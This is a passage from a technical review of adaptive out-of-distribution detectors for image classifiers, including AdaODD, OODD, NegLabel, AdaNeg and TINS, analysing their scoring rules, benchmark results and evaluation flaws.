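Large numbers of suspects cause a similar effect, because crowding shortens the distances. Let $q$ be the number of suspects per training sample around the input, and assume that both densities are nearly constant there. The suspects raise the neighbours' average weight to $(1+\kappa q)/(1+q)$ and shrink their distances by a factor of $(1+q)^{1/D}$. Compared with the plain detector, the size of the negative score therefore changes by a factor of

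$$\frac{1+\kappa q}{(1+q)^{1+1/D}}.$$

A factor above 1 makes the input look more like an outlier, and a factor below 1 makes it look more like ID data. The table uses $\kappa=5$.

| Suspects per training sample | Factor in 1 dimension | Factor in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 14.8 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3.1 |

If the suspects were a random sample of true outliers, equal in number to the training data, $q$ would be the density ratio. In the running example, this ratio is 14.8 at $x=2$. The plain detector narrowly flags that input, but AdaODD with $\kappa=5$ would accept it by a wide margin, because the input's score is only 0.3 times as negative. So in one dimension, having many true outliers makes AdaODD accept the most obvious ones.

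Judging by the ten-dimensional column, this failure may not matter much for images. Distances shrink so slowly in ten dimensions that the factor falls below 1 only when there are about ten million suspects per training sample. The factor hardly changes between 3 and 100 suspects per training sample, so a moderately suspicious region and an extremely suspicious one get nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues used $\kappa=100$ in their own one-dimensional experiment, which also avoids the problem unless there are very many outliers.

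When the detector collects its own suspects, a margin $\gamma$ above 1 gives further protection. As suspects crowd together, the scores of new outliers rise and reach $\gamma\lambda$ before they reach $\lambda$. Between these two thresholds, the detector usually flags inputs without storing them, which stops the crowding. At $\gamma=1$, the ImageNet setting, the thresholds are equal, so the crowding can continue. If a camera kept sending the same outlier image, each stored copy would add a neighbour at distance zero. With $k=1{,}000$ and an original score 25% below the threshold, the detector would start to accept the image after roughly 200 copies.

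### Why Zhang and colleagues reject the log ratio

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a log ratio would be the right score if true outliers were available. They tested this version:

$$S(x) = \frac1k\sum_{\text{suspects}} \lVert z-z_{(i)}\rVert\,s_{(i)} \;-\; \frac1k\sum_{\text{ID samples}} \lVert z-z_{(i)}\rVert\,s_{(i)},$$

where both sums run over the $k$ nearest neighbours. They used four sets of outliers and compared two ways of filling the outlier set. In one, they set aside 10% of the test set as known outliers beforehand. In the other, the detector collected low-confidence inputs as it went along.

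| Source of the outlier samples | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Known outliers, supplied in advance | 0.91% | 99.77% |
| Inputs that the detector collected itself | 99.77% | 1.82% |

They give two reasons for the collapse. The low-confidence set is empty when the test begins, so early scores are unstable. Some of the inputs added to it are also not outliers, which adds noise.

Neither reason explains an AUROC of 1.82%. Merely noisy scores would give an AUROC near 50%. Here almost every outlier scored higher than almost every ID input, so reversing the sign of the score would have given an AUROC of about 98%. AdaODD also starts with an empty set and collects its suspects in the same way, yet it lowered the average FPR95 on the paper's main benchmarks.

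The printed formula could explain this. While the low-confidence set is empty, the formula's first sum is zero and it gives the same scores as AdaODD. The scores differ once suspects enter the neighbourhood, because AdaODD subtracts their weighted distances and the printed formula adds them. If the input is again at $(2,2)$, with a suspect at $(2.5,2.5)$ and $\kappa=5$, the suspect is the only neighbour. The printed formula then gives a score of +3.5, higher than any ID input with only training neighbours can reach. The first outliers would receive low scores and enter the store, and later outliers near them would then receive the highest scores of all.

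The good result with known outliers is hard to reconcile with this reading, since outliers whose neighbours are known outliers should also score too high. The result would make sense if that experiment searched the two sets separately, as Δ-KNN does. For the input at $(2,2)$, the distance to the known outlier minus the distance to the nearest training point is $0.71-1.41=-0.71$, which has the right sign. The two rows of the table may therefore differ in more than the source of the outliers. Even with separate searches, the score would not be a log ratio, because it subtracts the distances rather than their logarithms.

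So the comparison is poor evidence that a ratio fails whenever a detector has to collect its own outliers. The detector in *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a counterexample. It searches an ID set and a self-collected outlier set separately and subtracts one similarity from the other. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its AUROC on far outliers was 93.6%, against 82.4% for the plain nearest-neighbour detector. In that test, the outlier set initially held low-confidence crops of training images, but starting with an empty set made little difference to overall performance.

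Yang and colleagues mixed 10,000 ID images with only 100 outliers and repeated the test five times. When the set started with no outliers, AUROC fluctuated more over the first few batches, then settled close to the values for the other starting sets. AdaODD's early problem is less instability than a lack of benefit, since its FPR is the same as the plain detector's until it has stored useful suspects.

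Errors in the low-confidence set are harder to avoid. Zhang and colleagues separate the low-confidence samples among an input's neighbours into true and false outliers, and note that too many false outliers will lower the AUROC. Their remedy is to raise the margin $\gamma$, so that the method stores only inputs with very low scores. In the extreme case it stores none, which leaves the plain detector.

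In the running example, the margin only slightly lowers the share of ID values among the first suspects. If outliers make up 10% of the test stream, that share is 46% at $\gamma=1$ and 43% at $\gamma=1.5$, while the share of outliers that the detector stores falls from 53% to 38%. If only 1% of inputs are outliers, about nine in ten of the first suspects are ID values at either setting. Each of these ID values carries the full weight $\kappa$ and lowers the scores of ordinary ID inputs nearby.

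## What did experiments with the high- and low-confidence rule find?

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested AdaODD on the running example and on photographs. Its average FPR was lower than the plain nearest-neighbour detector's on every benchmark, and on one it was 16% compared with 54%. But in most of these tests, the detector received only outliers after its threshold was set. A low FPR then means little unless the detector still accepts ID inputs. The researchers measured this separately, and only for some of the tests.

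### A test with known outliers

The first experiment uses the running example but gives the detector true outliers instead of having it collect suspected ones. Zhang and colleagues stored 5,000 ID values with weight 1 and added a varying number of known outliers with weight $\kappa=100$. They then scored 5,000 new outliers with $k=100$ and repeated the experiment 20 times. They report that even a few known outliers greatly lowered the FPR, which is close to 50% without them.

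A rough calculation shows why a few known outliers are enough. With $\kappa$ and $k$ both at 100, each known outlier among the neighbours lowers the score by its full distance from the input, while each training value lowers it by only a hundredth of its distance. At 1.96, the edge of the accepted region, the 100 nearest training values are about 0.086 away on average, so the threshold is about −0.086. For an input at 1.5, they are only 0.039 away on average, so the plain detector accepts it. Two known outliers at a distance of 0.03 would lower the score to about −0.10, below the threshold, and AdaODD would flag the input.

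With 40 known outliers and a fixed threshold, the same calculation gives an FPR of about 12%. The TPR falls to about 89%, because the detector also flags ID values near the known outliers. The plain detector could reach an FPR of 20% at that TPR just by raising its threshold. So about 27 points of the 35-point drop in FPR come from rejecting more ID values, and only 8 come from ordering the values better. With 5,000 known outliers, the FPR would be below 1%, but the detector would accept only about 70% of ID values. Zhang and colleagues plotted only the FPR, so their result doesn't show the drop in TPR.

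### Results on photographs

For CIFAR-10, the main outlier sets were SVHN's house numbers, Textures and three collections of scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365). The researchers trained one ResNet-18 network in the standard way and another with contrastive training, which gives images of the same category similar internal representations. For ImageNet, the outliers were iNaturalist plants, Textures and two collections of scenes (SUN and Places). The table gives the average FPR95 as reported.

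| ID data and network | Outlier sets | Nearest-neighbour detector | AdaODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 5 | 30.77% | 7.24% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 5 | 11.07% | 5.51% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training, harder outliers | 4 | 29.11% | 20.52% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 | 53.97% | 15.97% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 | 38.01% | 16.11% |

The improvement varied widely between outlier sets, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the FPR fell from 59% to 4.5% on iNaturalist, but only from 11.8% to 7.1% on Textures, where the plain detector already did well. With contrastive training on CIFAR-10, nearly all the improvement came from iSUN and Places365, and the FPR on LSUN stayed at 1.8%.

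Zhang and colleagues write that the larger ViT-B/16 network improves AdaODD further, but the average FPR was slightly higher than with ResNet-50. The increase came from Textures, where the FPR rose from 7% to 24%. ViT-B/16 helped on the plants and both scene collections.

The gain on ImageNet also looks larger against the 53.97% baseline than it would against the best detector available at the time. Sun and colleagues had already lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's average false positive rate to 38.47% with contrastive training, and to 26.45% by also limiting unusually large activations in the network. AdaODD reached 15.97%, well below both, without retraining. A fairer test would have run AdaODD on the contrastively trained ImageNet network, where the CIFAR-10 results suggest a smaller gain.

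Zhang and colleagues also built three competing detectors that retrain the network during use, whenever they detect an outlier. On four CIFAR-10 outlier sets, the retrained nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR of 20.76%, compared with 25.74% without retraining and 7.17% for AdaODD. Retraining took about 25 milliseconds per image and AdaODD about 6. The researchers conclude that retraining improved all three detectors, but the average FPR of the one based on an energy score rose from 36.84% to 38.91%. They attribute such failures to the noise in learning from one image at a time.

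The comparison for the Mahalanobis detector is also unreliable. Without retraining, the detector averages 39.07% in this experiment but 26.55% on the same four sets in the main comparison. The retrained version averages 33.84%, which is better than the first figure but worse than the second.

Scaling features to length 1 was essential on ImageNet, where omitting it raised AdaODD's average FPR by 66 points. On CIFAR-10, the FPR was slightly lower without scaling, but the detector accepted far fewer ID images. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly recommend setting $k$ to 1% of the training set, but the values they found best, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, are about 0.1%.

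### What the results imply about overlap

Zhang and colleagues say that AdaODD helps particularly when ID data and outliers overlap heavily, but they did not measure overlap in the photographs. A high FPR for the plain detector does not establish overlap, because a poor score can also cause false positives.

The results put an upper limit on the overlap in some cases. As shown earlier, the false alarm rate and the FPR of any rule add up to at least the overlap. On iNaturalist, AdaODD accepted 4.5% of the outliers and, when retested, rejected 6.5% of ID images. The two sets of features therefore overlap by at most about 11%, yet the plain detector accepted 59% of the outliers. Most of the plain detector's errors on this set came from its score, and AdaODD removed them using information already in the features.

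The harder CIFAR-10 tests are closer to the case of real overlap.

| Outlier set | Nearest-neighbour detector | AdaODD | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Resize | 30.16% | 12.48% | 59% |
| LSUN-FIX | 21.52% | 12.04% | 44% |
| ImageNet-FIX | 25.92% | 22.81% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.83% | 34.73% | 11% |

The relative gain is smallest on CIFAR-100, a near set for CIFAR-10, where AdaODD still accepted more than a third of the images. Overlap may make some of these errors unavoidable, but the sum of AdaODD's two error rates is too high here to give a useful upper bound on the overlap. The rule itself could also explain the small gain. CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 images and are spread across 100 categories, so most of a new outlier's neighbours may be training images even after the detector has stored many suspected outliers.

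The results on photographs support a narrower claim than the one about overlap. AdaODD helps most when outliers occupy a region of feature space that contains few ID examples, but the original score fails to separate that region from the ID data.

Mislabelled outliers complicate the ImageNet results further. *In or Out?* found that 59.5% of a sample from Places showed an object from an ImageNet category, compared with 25.6% for Textures and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants. AdaODD accepted only 33.6% of Places, so it must have flagged at least a quarter of the set even though those images showed an ImageNet object. It had apparently learned to flag images typical of Places, whether or not they contained an object from those categories. Those flags are correct if any image from another distribution counts as an outlier, but many are false alarms if the purpose is to withhold labels only for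 unknown objects.

### The storage margin and the true positive rate

The researchers varied the storage margin $\gamma$ on ImageNet and, after each run, tested the ID images again with the suspects still in memory.

| Margin $\gamma$ | ID images accepted afterwards | Average FPR | FPR on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 93.10% | 15.97% | 33.59% |
| 1.1 | 94.40% | 30.16% | 59.07% |
| 1.2 | 94.65% | 37.81% | 69.75% |
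| Infinite (no suspects) | 95.00% | 54.32% | 77.09% |

(The separate figures behind the 93.10% average to 93.20%, a small discrepancy in the paper.)

Widening the margin from 1.0 to 1.1 nearly doubles the average FPR. Many outliers must therefore score only slightly below the threshold, where the wider margin keeps them out of the low-confidence set. The change also lets the detector accept 1.3 percentage points more of the ID images.

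AdaODD's reported FPR95 is not always measured at a TPR of 95%. The threshold accepts 95% of ID images before the test begins, but the stored suspects then lower the scores of ID images near them. At $\gamma=1.0$, the setting used for the headline result, the detector accepts only about 93% of ID images. The plain detector's FPR of 53.97% is measured at a TPR of 95%, so the comparison favours AdaODD.

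A two-point difference in TPR can matter. In the running example, tightening the fixed threshold until it accepted 93.2% of ID values would lower the FPR from 47% to 36%. A similar effect could explain some of the 38-point drop on ImageNet, though probably not all of it. Resetting the final threshold to accept 95% of fresh ID images would have shown how much of the drop came from the lower TPR. AUROC also improved, from 85.0% to 94.7%, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they scored the ID images for this measure before or after adaptation.

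The last row of the margin table may not be a run of AdaODD. Its FPR on each set matches, to two decimal places, the one Sun and colleagues published for their detector with only 1% of the training images stored. That detector used the $k$-th distance, while AdaODD uses an average. The row still shows roughly what happens without suspects, but it does not isolate the effect of storing them.

The results are sensitive to $\gamma$, so it matters how the researchers chose it. They considered values from 1.0 to 2.0 for $\gamma$ and from 1 to 100 for $\kappa$, but describe a validation procedure only for $k$. They compared values of $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ on the same outlier sets used for the main results. *OpenOOD v1.5*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team), lists tuning a detector on its test outliers as a common evaluation error. If that happened here, the reported FPRs are lower than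 a developer without labelled outliers should expect. Without those outliers, the developer would see that a wide margin protects ID acceptance, but not that it nearly doubles the FPR.

### Streams that contain only outliers

In the main tests, the researchers follow the usual procedure for fixed detectors. They set the threshold on ID images, then run the outliers through the detector as a separate group. A fixed detector gives each image the same score in any order, so separating the groups doesn't affect its scores. For AdaODD, the separation means that every stored suspect is a true outlier, and that flagging an input always provides correct information about the next one.

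A detector that flagged every input after its first ten flags would have an FPR close to zero on a long stream of outliers, though it would have learned nothing about what outliers look like. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this concern, and their first answer is the retest of ID images. That detector would accept none of them, while AdaODD accepted about 93% on ImageNet, so AdaODD can still tell ID images from outliers after adapting.

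The retest compares ID images against a low-confidence set that contains no ID images, which cannot be guaranteed in ordinary use. It therefore does not show how well AdaODD would have done with ID images in the stream.

The researchers also tried three other streams, all with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. In the first, the four outlier sets arrived one after another, and the detector kept its stored suspects from one set to the next. In the second, the four sets arrived mixed together. In the third, they shuffled one outlier set at a time with CIFAR-10 validation images. The table gives the FPR on each set.

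| Test stream | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain nearest-neighbour detector | 24.53% | 25.29% | 25.55% | 27.57% |
| AdaODD, one outlier set alone | 2.17% | 5.80% | 4.90% | 15.82% |
| AdaODD, outlier sets in sequence | 2.17% | 5.37% | 2.10% | 3.83% |
| AdaODD, outlier sets mixed together | 1.13% | 5.17% | 2.59% | 5.69% |
| AdaODD, one outlier set shuffled with ID images | 2.32% | 5.48% | 4.87% | 14.97% |

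The largest change is on Textures, which came last in the sequence. Its FPR fell from 15.82% to 3.83% after the detector had stored house numbers and scenes. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that one kind of outlier helps to catch another. It may, but a larger low-confidence set can also lower the scores of ID images, so part of the improvement could come from a lower TPR. They do not report ID acceptance for this test.

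The most realistic of these tests mixed ID images and outliers in a shuffled stream, and the FPR hardly changed. This is evidence that AdaODD does not depend on receiving outliers alone, at least on these four sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the detector adding only ID samples it is highly confident about. That explains the high-confidence set but does not cover ID images that enter the low-confidence set.

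For this test, the researchers set the threshold on CIFAR-10's training images to avoid using the test images in advance. Training images usually score higher than new ID images because the network has already fitted them and their features are in the reference set. A threshold that accepts 95% of training images may therefore accept fewer than 95% of new ID images. The paper doesn't report what share of ID images the detector accepted in the shuffled stream, so the TPR behind its FPR could be 95% or considerably lower.

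Zhang and colleagues also mixed the outliers with CIFAR-10 images that had mild or severe random noise added. The FPR on each outlier set changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. They conclude that a change in the appearance of ID images has little effect on AdaODD. But noise is more likely to cause false alarms on the ID images, and the FPR does not count those false alarms.

### Outlier shares and later evidence

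Zhang and colleagues do not state what share of the shuffled stream consisted of outliers, but the usual dataset sizes allow an estimate. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) used 10,000 images each from SVHN and LSUN, 8,925 from iSUN and 5,640 from Textures. Mixing each set with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would give outlier shares of 50%, 50%, 47% and 36%, respectively. *FodFoM* (2024) used all 26,032 SVHN test images, which would raise the SVHN share to 72%.

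The experiments therefore probably never tested an outlier share of 10% or 1%, where ID images would make up more of the low-confidence set. The researchers also did not try a shuffled stream on ImageNet or on the harder CIFAR-10 outliers. The ImageNet omission is important because its margin of 1.0 would make every flagged ID image in a mixed stream a suspect.

Later researchers have made mixed streams part of their main tests. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) put equal numbers of ID images and outliers in every batch and also report results for other proportions. They discuss two earlier detectors that adapt during use, RTL and OODD, but not AdaODD. Yang and colleagues also left AdaODD out when they compared OODD with two other adaptive methods. Lu and colleagues describe AdaODD in their survey under the name AdaOOD. No independent reproduction of AdaODD's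 results is known, so the evidence for the size of the gains still comes from the original team's experiments.

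## Do later rules with two reference sets catch outliers that resemble the training data?

Several detectors published since AdaODD accept many fewer far outliers than the plain nearest-neighbour rule, but their gains on near outliers are smaller and less consistent. OODD, a close relative of AdaODD, is a good example because Yang and colleagues tested it on both near and far outliers with four ID datasets.

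### How OODD builds its two sets

To build OODD's ID set, Yang and colleagues take four random crops of each training image and keep the one that the classifier is most confident about. They then rank these crops by confidence within each category and store the features of the top half.

The outlier set is mainly a priority queue, a fixed-size list of the lowest-scoring inputs so far. OODD compares each new input with every stored ID crop by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The $K$-th highest similarity, $s_{\text{ID}}(x)$, is a provisional score. When the queue is full, a new input replaces the highest-scoring entry only if its own provisional score is lower. The queue holds up to 128 inputs for CIFAR-10, 512 for CIFAR-100, and 2,048 for ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-category version.

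To steady the early scores, Yang and colleagues fill the queue beforehand with low-confidence crops of training images. A few more such crops stay in the outlier set permanently. The final score is

$$S(x) = s_{\text{ID}}(x) - s_{\text{out}}(x),$$

where $s_{\text{out}}(x)$ is the similarity to the fifth most similar member of the outlier set.

Admission to the queue depends only on the provisional score, so wrongly storing one input can't make similar inputs more likely to be stored. AdaODD lacks this protection because the suspected outliers it stores change the scores it uses to choose what to store next.

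### The difference as a log density ratio

OODD's score is a log density ratio if both densities fall off exponentially with dissimilarity, $1-s$, at the same rate $b$:

$$p_{\text{ID}}(x) \propto e^{-b\,(1-s_{\text{ID}}(x))}, \qquad p_{\text{out}}(x) \propto e^{-b\,(1-s_{\text{out}}(x))}.$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = b\,\big[s_{\text{ID}}(x)-s_{\text{out}}(x)\big] + \text{constant} = b\,S(x) + \text{constant}.$$

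The left-hand side is $-\ln r(x)$, so under this assumption OODD ranks inputs exactly as the density ratio does, and the constant only moves the threshold. If the two densities fell at different rates, the similarities would need different weights. The outlier density here is also the density of the stored inputs, which are the most extreme ones and not a random sample of outliers.

The exponential assumption affects the ranking. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2(1-s)$, so OODD's score equals $(v^2-u^2)/2$, where $u$ is the distance to the ID set and $v$ the distance to the outlier set. Heng and Soh's Δ-KNN score uses $\ln(v/u)$ instead. For an outlier with $u=0.3$ and $v=0.2$ and an ID input with $u=0.9$ and $v=0.85$, OODD gives −0.025 and −0.044, which wrongly ranks the ID input as more likely to be an outlier. Δ-KNN gives −0.41 and −0.06, which is the right order. OODD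 gives little weight to differences at short distances, where outliers that resemble the training data are likely to be.

### Near and far results

The table gives the average FPR95 that Yang and colleagues report for the plain nearest-neighbour detector and for OODD.

| ID data | Near, plain | Near, OODD | Far, plain | Far, OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.01% | 36.01% | 24.27% | 17.44% |
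| CIFAR-100 | 61.22% | 56.98% | 53.65% | 24.74% |
| ImageNet-200 | 60.18% | 53.70% | 27.27% | 20.89% |
| ImageNet-1K | 70.87% | 71.41% | 34.13% | 27.63% |

OODD lowers the far rate on all four datasets. The near rate falls on two and rises slightly on the others. Even on CIFAR-100, where the far rate more than halves, the near rate falls by only 7% of its value. Near AUROC, which Yang and colleagues consider the more comprehensive measure, improves on all four datasets, including from 71.1% to 72.7% on ImageNet-1K. However, a detector in use has only one threshold, so gains at other thresholds don't improve its results.

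Yang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted, but they test on the OpenOOD benchmark, whose version 1.5 uses that name for the share of false alarms, meaning normal inputs flagged as outliers. If they used its evaluation code unchanged, the table shows false alarm rates. The contrast between near and far outliers would remain.

In tests on ImageNet-200, most of the improvement came from the queue. Used alone, it lowered the false positive rate from 30.4% to 21.5% on far outliers and from 60.6% to 53.9% on near outliers. Selecting ID crops helped a little. Using the permanent crops without the queue raised the rate on far outliers to 37.1%, so low-confidence pieces of training images are a poor substitute for real outliers.

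### Why far outliers benefit more

Yang and colleagues note that the low-scoring tails of near outliers and in-distribution images overlap considerably. The queue draws from those tails, so it stores some in-distribution images along with the outliers.

In the running example, a few ID values can spoil the comparison. Suppose 10,000 ID values and 10,000 outliers arrive, and a queue stores the 512 values with the lowest ID density. Because the example has one dimension, the score uses distance instead of cosine dissimilarity. The stored values all lie more than about 2.84 from 0, and nine in ten are outliers, but about 23 are ID values below −2.84. Of the stored values, the score uses only the fifth-nearest. The distance to it is about 1.0 at −1.9 and 0.9 at 1.9, so it barely indicates which side the outliers are on. At a TPR of 95%, this rule has an FPR of about 44%, against 47% for the fixed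 threshold and 24% for the true density ratio.

Even a clean queue would not represent every kind of outlier. The near outliers that cause false positives have high provisional scores, so the queue is designed to exclude them. The method can catch them only if they resemble other outliers with lower scores. The house numbers in SVHN look much alike, so a few hundred can represent the rest. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the false positive rate on SVHN fell from 52% to 9%. On the more varied scenes of Places365, it fell only from 61% to 51%. When CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers for CIFAR-10, the queue has 128 places for images from 100 categories.

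Yang and colleagues also tried starting OODD with a small number of real outliers from the same source as the test outliers. This lowered the false positive rate on near outliers from 71.4% to 68.7% on ImageNet-1K, but raised it from 40.7% to 44.7% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Poor selection of outliers is therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle. The features may not separate near outliers well enough, or the score may not use the features well.

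The queue also adapts slowly when the kind of outlier changes, because very low-scoring inputs from earlier datasets can stay in it indefinitely. Yang and colleagues ran Textures, Places365 and SVHN one after another without resetting the queue. The false positive rate on Textures was 35% when it came first and 45% when it came last, still below the plain detector's 54%.

### Outliers described in words

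Another group of detectors uses models such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its matching text similar vectors. The names of the ID categories can serve as the ID reference set, without any training images. CLIP's training data probably included many of the "outlier" categories, so tests of these detectors measure whether they can distinguish those categories from the listed ones, not whether they can recognise something entirely new.

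For the outlier set, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, use words. Their detector, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and measures how far each is from the ID names in CLIP's text space. It ranks the words by the 5th percentile of these distances, so that one unusual ID name can't exclude a word by itself, and keeps the 10,000 most distant as negative labels. If $t_i$ are the text vectors of ID names and $\tilde t_j$ those of negative labels, the score is

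$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{\cos(z,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\cos(z,t_i)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(z,\tilde t_j)/\tau}} .$$

The constant $\tau$ magnifies small differences. CLIP's similarities are typically around 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for others. At $\tau=0.01$, a common setting, raising a similarity by 0.01 makes its term 2.7 times as large.

This is another ratio rule, because

$$\frac{1}{S(x)} - 1 = \frac{\sum_j e^{\cos(z,\tilde t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\cos(z,t_i)/\tau}} .$$

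If the density around each name falls off exponentially, the right-hand side is a stand-in outlier density divided by an ID density, up to a constant. Unlike OODD, NegLabel adds up contributions from all reference points before comparing the two sets. With thousands of negative labels, an ID image may match one by chance. Jiang and colleagues reduce the effect of such matches by dividing the labels into groups, scoring the image against each group and averaging the scores.

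Using many negative labels helps separate outliers from ID images. Suppose an ID image matches each negative label with probability $p_1$ and an outlier does so with a higher probability $p_2$. With $M$ independent labels, the expected numbers of matches differ by $M(p_2-p_1)$, while the random variation grows only with $\sqrt M$. With 10,000 labels and hypothetical probabilities of 1% and 1.2%, the expected counts are 100 and 120, each with a standard deviation of about 10. For a near outlier, $p_2$ may be barely larger than $p_1$, in which case the two distributions of counts overlap almost completely.

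This is more likely because NegLabel discards words close to the ID names, which are the words most likely to describe near outliers. If "electric ray" is an ID category, NegLabel tends to discard the names of similar fish. In the experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues described earlier, adding near relatives of the ID categories reduced the FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k by about 20 points. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, NegLabel's reported FPR95 is 23.7% on far outliers and 69.5% on near ones.

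### Letting the outlier set follow the test images

AdaNeg, which Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang introduced in 2024, keeps NegLabel's words but adds images from the test stream. It stores the features of images it confidently flags in a memory organised by negative label. It then scores each later image once using the words and once using the stored features, and combines the two scores.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* that AdaNeg's vocabulary never changes. Their detector, CoEvo, updates both its image set and its word set. When it confidently flags an image as an outlier, it adds the five unused dictionary words closest to that image, and when it confidently accepts an image, it adds the five farthest away. It leaves both sets unchanged when the score is ambiguous.

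*TINS* creates new text vectors instead of choosing existing words. For each image that scores below 0.3, it adjusts an invented word in the phrase "a photo of ..." until the phrase's vector resembles the image. Because some low-scoring images are ID, the adjustment also pushes the vector away from each ID category's average image, calculated from 16 images. The detector then discards the vector if any category's average image is at least as close to it as to that category's own name. Adding learned vectors without any of the paper's safeguards gave an average FPR95 of 44.3% on four outlier sets, worse than the 25.4% of NegLabel, which learns nothing during use. The full method had 6.7%, and omitting only the push away from ID categories raised this to 10.0%.

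*TTL* (Ye, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by splitting each batch's suspected outliers into a more certain and a less certain group. Its detector learns text vectors that resemble the more certain group and moves those vectors away from the less certain group, which may contain ID images. In the paper's tests on the same four outlier sets, its average FPR95 was 12.5%, against 19.2% for AdaNeg.

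All these methods leave the ID names fixed. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue against this because CLIP's text and image vectors occupy different regions of the shared space, so even a perfect description may be a poor reference point for images. Their detector starts with NegLabel's text vectors and moves them towards the images it receives. Images with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 update the ID vectors, those at or below 0.05 update the outlier vectors, and the rest update neither.

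The table compares the methods with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and the same CLIP image network. SSB-hard and NINCO are the near outliers.

| Detector | What changes during use | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | Nothing | 69.5% | 23.7% |
| AdaNeg | Outlier images | 67.5% | 17.3% |
| CoEvo | Reference images and negative words | 64.6% | 15.2% |
| *TINS* | Learned negative texts | 57.9% | 13.0% |
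| Hu and colleagues | ID and outlier vectors | 52.9% | 13.2% |

The 2026 methods lower the false positive rate on near outliers, but proportionally less than on far ones. Relative to NegLabel's rates, the method of Hu and colleagues reduces false positives by 44% on far outliers and 24% on near ones. CoEvo has a lower FPR95 than AdaNeg on near outliers, but its AUROC is also lower (75.4% against 76.7%), so it doesn't rank near outliers against in-distribution inputs better overall.

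The method with the best result on near outliers also updates the ID vectors, which may partly explain its success. In a version without negative labels, updating only the ID vectors lowered the average FPR95 on four other outlier sets from 43.9% to 30.5%. Hu and colleagues don't report this test for near outliers.

False positive rates can vary widely within a near group, even when the average is low. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, *TINS* has a near average of 33.4%, against 59.1% for AdaNeg, but its rate is 15.6% on Tiny ImageNet and 51.3% on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues' method has a higher average, 45.7%, but a lower rate on CIFAR-10, 42.2%.

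Some of the apparent gains on the usual outlier sets may come from learning what a dataset looks like. *TINS* accepts only 12.7% of Places images, so, like AdaODD, it must flag many that show an ImageNet object. NINCO is a fairer test because its creators checked its images for ImageNet objects. AdaNeg accepts 60.1% of the outliers in NINCO, and the newer method of Hu and colleagues improves on this but still accepts 50.6%.

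### Arrival order and outlier share

A detector that learns during use may score an image differently depending on which images came before it. *TINS* tests two extreme orders, all ID images first and all outliers first, with outliers from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. InterNeg, another 2026 method, also learns negative texts from test images but doesn't push them away from the ID categories.

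| Order | InterNeg | *TINS* |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 14.04% | 6.72% |
| All ID images first | 4.08% | 3.55% |
| All outliers first | 9.11% | 5.57% |

Both methods do better in the extreme orders than in the shuffled one. When ID images come first, part of the improvement probably comes from the test itself. Each new negative text adds to the denominator of the score, so scores tend to fall as the outlier set grows. *TINS* reduces this effect by averaging over groups but may not remove it. ID images then score higher than outliers partly because they arrive earlier. The evaluation sets one threshold after all images have been scored, so this drift improves the measured results. A detector with a threshold fixed in advance would not benefit in the same way.

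That explanation doesn't cover the reverse order, where drift should favour the outliers. *TINS* has some protection there because it learns from an image before giving that image its final score, so even the first outlier can be scored against a negative text made from its own features. The outlier set also fills with true outliers before any ID image can enter it, which may help when the ID images arrive.

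Hu and colleagues' method depends less on the order of the images. Its average FPR95 is 12.8% when the images are shuffled, 13.3% when ID images come first and 13.8% when outliers come first. Neither paper runs these tests on near outliers, where early mistakes should be more common.

The outlier share has a larger effect. In tests with SUN as the outliers, *TINS* has an FPR95 of 2.5% when ID images and outliers are equally common. The rate rises to 3.5% with ten ID images for each outlier and to 12.2% with fifty, which is still below NegLabel's 20.5% in the standard SUN test. When outliers are rare, they supply few useful examples, and ID images have more chances to enter the outlier set.

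CoEvo's results follow a similar pattern, rising from 5.3% at equal numbers to 14.8% with 100 ID images for each outlier. But these figures are probably the share of ID images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, although Tang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted. When the stream contained only 100 ID images, every reported rate was a whole percentage. When it contained 10,000 ID images and 100 outliers, the rates had two decimal places, such as 14.77%, which fits a share of ID images. Some near and far figures in the earlier table may have the same problem, so small differences between its rows mean little.

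### Storing only confident ID inputs

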